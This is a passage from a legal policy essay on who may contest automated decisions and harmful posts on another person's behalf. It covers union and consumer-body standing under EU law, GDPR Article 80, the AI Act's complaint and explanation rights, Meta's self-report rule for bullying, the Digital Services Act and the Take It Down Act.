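The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, 2017). According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel with teachers on it to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. A panel can raise whether test scores are a good way to judge teachers, a question the court would not take up.

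### Couriers and drivers in the EU

An app can cut off a driver's work in a moment, rather than over several years as Houston did with teachers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The article also describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. Trade unions brought that case, and they have a clear reason to challenge a strike penalty because it weakens their members' ability to act together.

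The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers' representatives a way to contest an algorithm's decisions without going to court. Article 11 entitles people who work through a platform to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports. They can also ask the platform to review a decision, as can representatives acting on their behalf in accordance with national law or practice. The platform must reply to the worker within two weeks, in writing and with reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

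A union can therefore argue that the software got one courier's case wrong, which UPU could not do for Mr Capone under *Hunt*. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and it requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Member states must let representatives take part in court and administrative proceedings to enforce the directive.

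Most workers cannot use these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Until a country passes its law, a union there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform.

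Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that in September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government for a bill. Estonia has passed its law, and if that law follows the directive, a union there can ask a delivery app to reconsider a courier's suspension. But Estonia's expert thought that UPU would have no standing, which would mean that an association of unemployed people still could not join a claimant's case against the state.

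### When leaders and members disagree

Few people join a union or an association with lawsuits in mind. Some of UPU's members may only have wanted help with a form. Others may think that the program catches cheats and improves the reputation of honest claimants. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 abortion-drug case, Justice Thomas objected that an association can seek relief for all its members even if only one has been injured.

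Houston's teachers had conflicting interests in EVAAS. It compared teachers with an average, so some of the union's members presumably did well and might have wanted to keep it. If the union had asked the district to recalculate one member's score, that might have lowered another's. The union instead demanded that the district stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss people, which was easier to defend to all its members because a teacher with a good score one year could have a bad one the next.

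In Italy, an association that sues in its own name must show that the decision harms the purpose set out in its statutes, and adding up its members' individual interests is not enough. An organisation that brings a collective action in a Dutch civil court must meet conditions on transparency and good governance, be non-profit, and first try to settle with the defendant. These rules keep out organisations set up just to sue and limit the rest to causes their members could have expected, but an organisation can meet them without its members agreeing with a particular case.

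An association can close much of that gap by asking its members before it sues and again before it settles. The American split between patterns and individual results also limits the harm from a bad decision by its leaders. If UPU argues badly and loses on discrimination, Mr Capone should still be able to use his employer's letter to contest his own order. A settlement should not take that away from him unless he agrees.

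A union should get a worker's mandate before requesting human review of that worker's suspension, even if the worker is a member. The review may bring up customers' complaints, ratings or an accusation of theft, and the worker may prefer to move to another app. Getting the mandate is easy when the worker has come to the union for help. The directive leaves the details to national law and practice, so the governments that missed the deadline can still write this requirement into their laws.

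## Can a consumer or privacy body act without anyone's mandate?

Some European countries let a consumer or privacy organisation complain or sue without a mandate from anyone. Unlike a union, which can ask its members before it sues, such an organisation often has no members among the people an AI system has made decisions about, and may not know who they are. It can usually ask a court to stop an unlawful practice, but it can't get a decision about one person changed and rarely wins anyone money.

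### What Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person mandate a non-profit body to act for them. Article 80(2) lets each EU country allow the same kind of body to act "independently of a data subject's mandate". Where a country allows this, the body can complain to a data-protection regulator, challenge the regulator's decision in court and sue the organisation that processes the data. It cannot claim compensation, because Article 80(2) leaves out that right and Recital 142 rules out such claims without a mandate.

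Suppose Mr Capone's lender ignores everyone who asks for a human review of its software's refusals. In a country that uses the Article 80(2) option, the privacy charity could sue without his signature, and a court could order the lender to review refusals on request. But neither Article 80(2) nor Article 80(1) would entitle the charity to request a review for him. He would also have to claim any losses himself or sign a mandate for the charity to claim them.

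The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in 2022 that the option in Article 80(2) has no effect until a country provides for it in national law. Countries have done so unevenly. Germany passed no law specifically for Article 80(2) and relies on older statutes that let consumer associations seek injunctions against businesses. France has a group action for data protection, and the Netherlands handles such cases under its general law on collective actions.

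The German approach would not help with Mr Capone's benefit case. The injunctions statute covers data that "an undertaking" collects from consumers, so a charity could use it against the lender but probably not against a benefit office. Article 80(2) itself has no such limit.

In 2021, after a review that Parliament had required, the UK government decided not to let organisations act without a mandate. It concluded that there was too little evidence of systemic failure to justify the burden on businesses, the courts and the regulator. Later that year the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google*, a claim that the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd had brought for roughly four million iPhone users who had not asked him to. It held that he could not win damages for them without proving what Google had done with each person's data and what harm that had caused.

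### How the EU's court has interpreted the rule

The 2022 ruling (C-319/20) came from a dispute over free games that other companies offered in Facebook's App Center. A notice told users that playing allowed the game's maker to obtain some of their data and publish their scores in their name. One game could also post a user's status and photos. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, argued that the notice did not give users the information they needed for valid consent. It had no mandate and did not claim that Facebook had violated any particular user's rights.

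Two Berlin courts ruled for vzbv. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also thought that Facebook had broken the law, but it was unsure whether vzbv still had standing. German procedure requires a claimant to keep its standing until the last appeal is over, and the GDPR had begun to apply while the case was running. On one reading, Article 80(2) required an actual infringement of someone's rights, and the GDPR left enforcement mainly to regulators.

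The Court of Justice held that the GDPR did not prevent vzbv from suing. Article 80 can cover a consumer association, because protecting consumers is likely to involve protecting their data. The association does not have to identify anyone beforehand. Describing the affected group can be enough, because the GDPR protects "identifiable" people as well as those already identified.

The association also does not have to prove a specific violation. Article 80(2) requires only that it "considers" that processing has infringed someone's rights, so it may sue if the processing is liable to affect people's rights, even if it cannot show that anyone suffered harm. The Court reasoned that these suits are meant to prevent infringements and could not do so if an association had to wait for an individual victim. It also accepted that national law may let associations raise data-protection breaches through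 consumer law, as vzbv had done.

For automated decisions, the rule on groups matters most. A charity suing a lender under Article 80(2) would avoid the problem that defeated the two writers in the SyRI case, who could not link the system to their own lives. It could describe its group as everyone the lender's software refused in the past year, without knowing their names. This would help people who don't know that software judged them, and people who don't want a charity to see their finances. The easy test only decides who can sue, and the charity would still have to prove that the lender broke the law.

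The German judges then questioned whether a failure to inform people is an infringement that occurs "as a result of the processing", as Article 80(2) requires. A company must inform people by the time it collects their data, so one could argue that the failure comes before the processing. In July 2024 the Court of Justice rejected this argument in its second Meta ruling (C-757/22), because people cannot give informed consent if they do not know why a company wants their data or who will receive them. A body may therefore sue over missing information, as long as the processing is not purely hypothetical. The Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling in March 2025, and vzbv won more than a decade after it had sued.

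The second ruling concerned information about purposes and recipients. The GDPR also requires companies to tell people about automated decisions that fall under Article 22 and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The ruling's reasoning should therefore let a charity sue a lender that hides its software's role in decisions. Such a suit would respect people's choices better than most, because it would result in a notice that lets each person decide whether to contest the decision.

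Businesses may be able to sue as well. In C-21/23, decided in October 2024, a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, and a competitor argued that customers first had to consent to the use of their health data. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not stop countries from letting competitors bring such claims under the rules on unfair commercial practices. In some countries, a rival bank could therefore sue Mr Capone's lender over unlawful automated refusals. The bank would be protecting its own business and would have no duty to the lender's customers. This conflict does little harm if the bank only asks the court to make the lender obey the law, but a competitor should not negotiate what the customers receive.

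### Stopping a practice and winning redress

EU countries have had to apply the Representative Actions Directive since June 2023. It requires them to let approved organisations, called qualified entities, sue businesses that harm or may harm consumers collectively by breaching certain EU laws, including the GDPR.

To sue in another EU country, a qualified entity must be a solvent non-profit organisation with at least 12 months of public work for consumers. It must also be independent of anyone else with an economic interest in the case, such as a competitor of the defendant. Countries may approve public bodies and may set their own conditions for domestic suits, as long as these fit the directive's aims. The privacy charity could qualify if it also works to protect consumers. UPU would find it harder to qualify, and the directive would not help it against the benefit office, because the directive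 covers only claims against traders.

An entity can ask a court to stop a practice, to award redress, or both. The conditions differ considerably.

| | Stopping a practice | Winning redress |
|---|---|---|
| Do consumers have to agree? | No | Yes, by opting in or by not opting out, as national law decides; people who live in another country must always opt in |
| Must the entity prove loss? | No, and it need not prove intent or negligence either | Generally yes, since redress makes up for a loss |
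| What can the court order? | An end to the practice, or a ban on starting it | Compensation, repair, replacement, a lower price, a refund or the end of a contract |
| Can a consumer still sue alone? | Yes | Not over the same matter against the same trader, if they are part of the action |

The GDPR does not allow compensation claims without a mandate, and the directive leaves the enforcement rules of the laws it lists, including the GDPR, intact. A consumer who opts in to an action has probably given something close enough to a mandate. Someone who merely fails to opt out may not have, and lawyers disagree about whether an opt-out action can recover compensation for them.

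### What the AI Act adds

Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds the Act to the directive's list as point 68. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act as amended that month. A qualified entity can now bring a representative action against a business that breaks the AI Act in a way that may harm consumers.

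Many of the duties a consumer or privacy body might want to enforce do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). These systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and software that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

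Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems. The complainant doesn't need a mandate or an injury. The researcher who notices the pattern in Naboo's figures could therefore complain, as could UPU, although a US federal court would turn the researcher away. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system, and it can order the company to correct the system or withdraw it from the market.

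However, Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority to consider complaints in its market surveillance work. The GDPR gives a stronger right to people who complain about the use of their own data. They can go to court if the regulator does not deal with their complaint, although the regulator may refuse abusive complaints.

Article 86 is much narrower. Only an affected person can demand an explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

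The difference between the two articles makes sense because a complaint about a system need not reveal anything about Mr Capone, whereas an explanation of his refusal might reveal his debts. Article 86 does not mention representatives, but he should be able to have the charity request an explanation on his behalf, just as he can have it request access to his data.

Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Article 85 is already useful against practices that the Act bans outright. From 2 December 2026, the bans extend to certain AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Someone who comes across such a system can then complain without appearing in any of the images.

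It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems do not apply until December 2027. Mr Capone probably cannot rely on it before then. Even afterwards, the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market unless the design changes significantly. His lender could therefore keep using an old program without owing him an explanation under Article 86, though he might get one through the GDPR's right of access. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

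Enforcement of Article 86 may also be weak. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, which omits the duty to explain from the duties that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, though countries can set other penalties. A qualified entity may be a better enforcer than a regulator. It could not demand an explanation on Mr Capone's behalf, but it could sue a lender that routinely refused to give explanations.

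UPU might also learn something indirectly, through an equality body. Under Article 77 as amended, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. UPU has no such right, but it can give an equality body its evidence and a reason to request the documents.

### The Cologne case

In 2025 a German consumer organisation sued to stop Meta's AI training on people's posts before it started. The organisation did not need anyone's mandate to sue, but the case concerned the use of the posts rather than a decision about any person.

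Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and on their exchanges with its AI. Training would begin on 27 May, and users could object. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an interim injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. It argued that Meta had no legal basis for the training under the GDPR, and that combining Facebook and Instagram data in one training set would breach the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms.

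The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building AI that suits European languages and cultures, and needed the data to do so. It found that users' rights did not outweigh that interest, partly because users had six weeks to object through a simple form. The court also held that the Digital Markets Act prohibits linking one user's data across services, but not mixing de-identified data in bulk.

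The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health. The court held that this prohibition did not protect information that users had made public themselves. If somebody else had posted it, the person concerned would have to ask for its removal. This requirement disadvantages the people whom a suit without a mandate would help most, such as those who do not know that a neighbour has written about their illness.

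Freshfields, a law firm, found the decision convincing, while Germany's federal data-protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) objected that the court had relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that Ireland's regulator, which leads the EU's supervision of Meta, had issued the night before the hearing. Pesch relies partly on accounts from two people who attended the hearing, one of whom was involved on the claimant's side. In noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems said that a claimant must prove much more for an interim injunction than in an ordinary case, and that Verbraucherzentrale NRW could still win an ordinary case.

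At the hearing, Hamburg's data-protection regulator had announced an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. After the judgment he dropped the plan to keep the European position consistent, and Meta started training on 27 May, as Pesch recounts. A month later SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training. The court dismissed the application in August because the matter was not urgent enough.

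Justice Blackmun's worry about outsiders who lose cases fits these events fairly well. The Cologne judgment did not take away any user's right to object or sue, but it helped persuade a regulator to drop the action he had planned. Nobody can tell whether he would have acted without the suit, since he announced his plan at the hearing. The organisation also had good reason to sue early, because removing someone's posts from a trained model is difficult. With more time, it might have found evidence that was harder for the court to dismiss.

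### Objections to acting without a mandate

vzbv defends these suits on the ground that some regulators struggle to control how large technology companies collect data. The Cologne dispute gives this some support, since regulators in Hamburg and Ireland disagreed about Meta while its start date approached. For people who will never hear of a violation, an organisation may be the only likely challenger.

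Critics worry about people whose rights depend on a suit they never chose. An order to stop a practice takes little from them. If the charity loses against the lender, Mr Capone can still use his payslip to contest his refusal. Some customers may be worse off if the charity wins, such as those who liked getting a loan within a minute. Dutch data-protection law partly addresses this by barring an organisation from basing a collective action on the processing of someone's data if that person objects.

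Redress for people who have not opted out is more serious, because they can lose their own claims without noticing. Germany avoids this by requiring consumers to register for redress actions. The Netherlands generally includes residents unless they opt out, which brings in many people who would not fill in a form over a small sum. The Dutch approach works well when a company has wrongly charged thousands of customers a fee in the same way, but badly for refused loans, because one applicant may have lost a house and another nothing, and a single settlement could undervalue the worst cases.

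Funding can also distort a case, because companies that finance lawsuits usually want a share of the winnings and may prefer a quick payment to a change in the software. The directive requires countries that allow such funding to prevent conflicts of interest, and it bars suits against a competitor of the funder. Courts can require an entity to refuse or change its funding, or can deny it standing. Suits under Article 80(2) attract less of this money because they win no compensation, so the organisations that bring them depend on donors, members or the state. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, for example, is state-funded, according to Ludwig Burger of Reuters. A poor country with few donors may have the legal power but no organisation able to use it.

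Protection also depends on national rules. The same privacy charity could sue a lender in Germany, if it met the conditions there, but would need a mandate in the UK. The directive narrows these differences within the EU by letting approved entities sue in other member states, but it doesn't cover complaints against public authorities. Lawmakers could close that gap by making Article 80(2) compulsory. They have an opportunity because the European Commission proposed other changes to the GDPR in November 2025, which Parliament and Council were still negotiating as of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

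## Who should be able to report content that targets someone else?

A privacy charity may need years to stop an unlawful practice, but someone who finds an abusive post about a friend wants it removed the same day. The quickest way to request this is to report the post to the platform. A person or organisation that reports content is called a notifier. On most large platforms, anyone with an account can report a post, but the platform might not act unless the notifier is also the target.

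Large platforms use software to scan posts and pick out those that staff should review. If the software finds nothing wrong with a post or ranks it too low for review, the post stays up and the person it targets hears nothing. A report is then often the first challenge to that automated decision.

### Meta's self-report rule

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans the worst kinds of bullying whoever the target is. These include urging a particular person to commit suicide, threatening to publish someone's home address, and making degrading sexual fakes of someone. Meta generally does not need to hear from the target before it removes such content.

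For milder bullying, Meta applies a self-report rule. A private adult must personally report the following kinds of post before Meta will remove them:

- targeted cursing,
- claims about the person's love life, sexual orientation or gender identity,
- calls to exclude the person,
- negative claims about their character or ability, and
- expressions of contempt or disgust.

Most children do not have to report these kinds of posts themselves. But even a child must personally report some others, such as unwanted edited pictures or comparisons of their looks with someone else's. Adult public figures get no protection from any of these posts, even if they report them.

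Meta has this rule because a report from the target shows that they feel bullied. "You useless idiot" can be a joke between old friends or the hundredth insult from a former colleague. A reviewer who sees only the words cannot tell which, and a passing stranger usually can't either.

If Mr Capone's neighbour had captioned the photograph "useless layabout" instead of "benefit cheat", Mr Capone's own report might get the post removed under this rule, but his friend's would achieve nothing. Meta might leave the actual caption up even if Mr Capone reported it himself, because its ban on negative character claims exempts criminal allegations against adults.

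Meta's written policy already gives representatives a role. When Meta has extra information about a case, it will remove content that would normally need the target's report if "an authorized representative of the target" confirms that it is unwanted, even if the target has died. But the policy doesn't say how representatives can prove their authority, and in ordinary reviews Meta still checks whether the notifier matches the target.

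### Nine reports from the wrong people

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the rule in April 2025. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerns two posts. One was a Facebook video in which a woman confronts a transgender woman for using the women's bathroom at a US university. The caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". About 43,000 people viewed the video, and nine users reported it. Meta found no violation, and one of the nine appealed to the Board.

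The woman in the video had not reported the post. Meta told the Board that if she had, it would have found that the post broke the rule on claims about gender identity. The Board agreed unanimously that the rule did not apply without her report. Even if she had reported the post, Meta would have kept it up as newsworthy, so the case is weak evidence of the harm the rule does, though it shows clearly how the rule works.

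The other post, on Instagram, misgendered a transgender girl who had won a state-level race. As a minor, she did not need to report it herself, but Meta and most of the Board considered her a voluntary public figure, so the protection did not apply to her. A minority objected that a child does not choose fame by entering a race.

A majority of the Board upheld Meta's decisions on both posts and considered self-reporting an appropriate way to confirm that a target feels attacked. Without it, a broad ban on bullying could also prohibit satire and people's jokes about themselves. But the Board was concerned about the burden on targets, who have to find the abuse and report it themselves. It noted that Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would use software less to look for minor violations, which could leave targets with more of this work.

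The Board recommended that Meta let users designate connected accounts, such as a sister's or a close friend's, that could report bullying on their behalf when the self-report rule applies. It also recommended that Meta change how it chooses which report to review when several people report the same post.

Meta's software merges reports about a single post and picks one to represent them all, so it matters which one it picks. Suppose nine strangers and the target all report an insult. If the reviewer receives a stranger's report, the self-report rule will seem unmet, and the insult will stay up even though the target did everything Meta requires. The Board wanted Meta to pick the report most likely to come from the target.

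### Why Meta hesitates

Meta accepted neither recommendation outright in the replies it added to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) in June 2025. It promised to assess whether connected accounts were feasible, but wrote that reporting for others is "technically difficult" at its scale and "may be subject to abuse". It had already told the Board that it would struggle to define how close a notifier must be to the target and to check what notifiers told it.

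Meta's programme for US middle and high schools gives priority to reports from participating schools, but where a policy requires self-reporting, the pupil must still make the report. Parents can ask Meta to remove violating content on behalf of children under 13.

On the choice of which report to review, Meta replied that if people report a post at different times, staff review it more than once before the software starts automatically marking it as acceptable. This makes it more likely that someone sees the target's report but does not guarantee it. It would be simpler to find the target's report among those received and review that one.

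A year later, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* table, updated on 5 June 2026, still listed both ideas as under assessment. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta had changed the status of the idea about choosing reports to partial implementation, but the work it described was still exploratory.

Later that month, the Board asked for connected accounts again, this time for intimate images. The Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes how an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day but did not rank it high enough for human review. Two users then reported it as pornography, but nobody reviewed their reports either. One of them told the Board that the video was an AI-generated imitation of a friend, who had not consented and had already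 closed her account.

When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided that the video could stay up for adults. They explained that they had no sign the woman was "a real person" because she had not reported it. If she had, Meta would have treated the video as an intimate image shared without consent and removed it. So the harassment that had apparently driven her off Instagram also made her less likely to see the video and report it. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video.

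Meta's latest answer, in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on 22 September, is that it is still assessing connected accounts. It says the main obstacle is verifying, at scale, that someone reporting content has the depicted person's authority. Without that check, people could make false claims about images that consenting adults had chosen to share.

The Board's proposal weakens this objection because users would choose the connected accounts in their own settings. Meta would know whom they had authorised, so it wouldn't have to believe everyone who claims to speak for a friend. It would still have to work out whether a post is about that user, but it already has to do so when people report posts about themselves. For intimate images, Meta even treats a report from someone with the same name as the person depicted as a sign that consent is missing.

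The danger of abuse is more serious. A controlling husband could insist that his wife designate him, then report her friends' jokes until they stopped writing to her. As with other representatives, the simplest safeguard is to tell her about each report and let her withdraw it. A connected account's report would not remove a post unless a reviewer found that the post broke a rule.

Connected accounts would not have helped the woman in the video, because she no longer had an account and so could not have chosen anyone. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider letting people report intimate images of someone they recognise if that person has no account. That would bring back Meta's verification problem, but a friend's report could at least prompt a reviewer to look for other signs that the video imitates a real person.

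### When nobody reviews the report

Letting more people report does little good if the platform ignores their reports. In May 2021, a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of a woman with bruises on her face and body. The caption joked that she had misspelled "veil" as "donkey" in a letter to her husband, that he had beaten her for it, and that she deserved it. She was in fact a Syrian activist, and people believed to be linked to the Assad regime had beaten her. The post got about 20,000 views.

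According to the Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence*, a user reported the post three times in February 2023, when it had been up for nearly two years. Meta ranks reports by signals such as how widely the post is spreading and how severe the suspected violation is, and its system closes any report that nobody reviews within 48 hours. The system closed these reports without review, and the post stayed up until the Board took the case. Meta then admitted in *Image of Gender Based Violence* (2023) that it had left the post up in error.

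The self-report rule does not explain this failure, because Meta removed the post without a report from the activist. Its ban on mocking a serious injury did not require one. The notifier had reported the post under violence and incitement, but it broke the rules on bullying. Notifiers often have to guess which rule applies, and experts told the Board in the later video case that broad categories such as nudity or harassment lead to inconsistent results.

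Even targets can struggle to get a review. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's decision to disable an account that had made severe threats against a journalist. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, says the journalist had to use her contacts inside Meta to get the threats reviewed. SMEX's helpdesk received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026, and the organisation believes that platforms have become slower to respond. People turn to a helpdesk when ordinary reporting has failed or frightens them, so this count doesn't measure how often reports fail. But a report from a sister with a connected account would have joined the same queue as the journalist's.

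### The EU lets anyone notify

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services, including social networks, to let any person or organisation notify them of content that the notifier considers illegal. The notifier does not need authorisation from the target or any connection with them. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and include a statement that the notifier believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. It should normally also give the notifier's name and email address, except when it concerns child sexual abuse.

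The service must decide on the notice carefully and not arbitrarily, tell the notifier the result, and disclose whether it used automation. According to *How to Report Illegal Content in Posts on the Facebook App* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, the user starts by opening the menu on a post, choosing to report it and selecting "Report as unlawful". Facebook does not tell the poster who made the report, which protects a friend or neighbour who fears retaliation.

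Article 16 replaces the self-report rule only where the content is illegal. "Useless layabout" is unlikely to break the law in most countries, so Meta may still require Mr Capone to report it himself. Some laws also leave the matter to the target. German prosecutors, for example, generally pursue an insult only if the person insulted asks them to, for much the same reason that Meta wants a self-report.

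"Benefit cheat" is more likely to be illegal, because a false accusation of fraud can be defamatory. A stranger may report it to Facebook under Article 16, but probably doesn't know whether Mr Capone cheated, and neither does the reviewer. According to the Act's preamble, a service may sometimes need to know the notifier's identity to judge whether content is illegal. A notice from Mr Capone with his employer's letter attached would be much more useful than ten notices from people who only saw the post.

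Under Article 22, national regulators can give trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and submit notices carefully and accurately. Platforms must give these organisations' notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but may still reject them. If such a rule had covered the photograph of the Syrian activist, a women's rights organisation with this status could have got a person to review it.

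A trusted flagger, however expert, has to ask a person whether they consented to an image, and most people who are harassed online have never dealt with such an organisation. The Board similarly thought that Meta's own trusted partners, whose reports about intimate images the company accepts, would probably not do enough for first-time victims.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, platforms must accept requests from victims or "their authorized representatives". A platform must therefore remove an image when a mother or lawyer acting for the person in it asks, but not when a stranger does.

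A request must be signed and must identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication. The Act does not require proof of the representative's authority. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

These duties took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, enforces them. The FTC announced a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no way to make them (FTC, 2026). A violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the FTC also urged platforms to make requests easy for people without accounts. The woman in the Instagram video would have needed this, but she probably could not have used the Act, because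 it covers nudity and sexual conduct rather than visible underwear.

The FTC's first warnings went to 12 companies that offer AI tools for altering images and seemed to have no proper process for removal requests, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*. The letters concern whether a company accepts requests at all, so they do not show how quickly platforms remove images or how many requests are false. Large platforms had gaps too. In its June 2026 decision, the Board noted that only residents of Texas and Florida could use Meta's special form for intimate images, although Meta was extending it to the rest of the country and people could use the ordinary report button.

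Experts warn that the Act may do little for victims and could at worst make censorship easier, according to the news site techyes. The Act's incentives partly support the concern about censorship. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image that it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Platforms have only two days to investigate, and the Act creates no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. Someone could therefore pose as an adult performer, or as the performer's representative, to get lawful work taken down.

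For intimate images, this risk is worth taking. A platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but it can't make people forget a real one that stayed up for a month. The risk would be greater for negative claims about someone's character. If platforms had to remove those within 48 hours of a signed request, landlords, employers and local politicians would soon use such requests to get criticism of themselves removed.

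The Act also weakens Meta's argument that it cannot verify representatives. Since May, Meta has had to handle requests from representatives in the United States, where a false request can take down a lawful image. If a connected account falsely reported an insult, it would usually do less damage.

Some tools let the depicted person act once instead of reporting each post. Through StopNCII.org, which Meta helped to develop, an adult can create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image, and participating platforms use it to find copies. The person still has to know that the image exists.

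### What the reviewer needs from the target

These rules are easier to compare if we ask what a reviewer can't find out without the target.

| Content | What only the target can tell the reviewer | Whose report should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, urging suicide, mocking an injury | Usually nothing | Anyone's |
| Insults and remarks about private life | Whether they are unwelcome | The target's or a connected account's |
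| Intimate images | Whether the person consented | The depicted person's or a representative's |
| Accusations of wrongdoing | Often what really happened | Anyone's, but the target may have to supply the evidence |

Meta and the EU largely follow the first row, and the Syrian activist's case shows that the remaining difficulty there is getting someone to read the report. For intimate images, the Take It Down Act goes further than Meta's usual practice by letting representatives report. The Board would go even further for AI-generated imitations of real people, which it considers non-consensual by default. The reviewer then needs to know only that the woman is real, which a friend can often show.

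Insults are the strongest case for letting only the target report. But even when a reviewer needs an answer from the target, someone else could start the process. After a stranger's report, the platform could tell the target that a post about them has been reported, without showing it, and let them choose whether to have it reviewed. This would reach people who do not know that the post exists, and they could still decide that it was only a joke.

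Some people would rather not know that a post targets them, and harassers could report harmless posts just to trigger messages to the target. The platform should therefore ask the target only once about each post and let people switch the messages off. It also cannot ask someone it cannot identify. But if a friend reported the "useless layabout" post and named Mr Capone's account, Facebook would only have to send Mr Capone one question.

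## Who can appeal a moderation decision for someone else?

Suppose Mr Capone's friend reports the "benefit cheat" post to Facebook as illegal, and Facebook decides to leave it up. Under the Digital Services Act, the friend can appeal. Mr Capone probably can't, although the post shows his face, because he neither wrote nor reported it. He would first have to report it himself.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) provides three ways to challenge a platform's decision. Users of Meta's platforms can also appeal to the Oversight Board.

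| Where to go | Author of the post | Notifier | Non-profit with a mandate | What a successful challenge achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own complaint system (Article 20) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with priority | The platform reverses its decision |
| An outside dispute body (Article 21) | Yes | Yes | Yes | A decision that the platform may reject |
| A national regulator (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps an investigation of the platform, but no ruling on the post |
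| The Oversight Board (Meta only) | Yes | Yes | Article 86 does not apply | A ruling on the post that binds Meta |

An organisation that reported a post counts as the notifier, so it needs no mandate to appeal. It does need a mandate to appeal on behalf of the post's author or another notifier.

The Act gives outsiders more power to get a post removed than to get one restored. Anyone can report a post and then appeal if the platform leaves it up. But if Facebook deletes Mr Capone's own post about the benefit office, a reader who thinks the deletion was wrong has no decision of their own to appeal. There are good reasons for this. Platforms have to tell authors why they removed a post, whereas the target of an abusive post may never see it. An author may also be happy for an old post to stay down.

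As a result, uninvited appeals are all requests for removal. If someone else's appeal gets a post removed, its author can appeal against the removal. If the neighbour did so, Article 20 would not require Facebook to tell Mr Capone, and the post could reappear without his knowing why.

### Complaining to the platform

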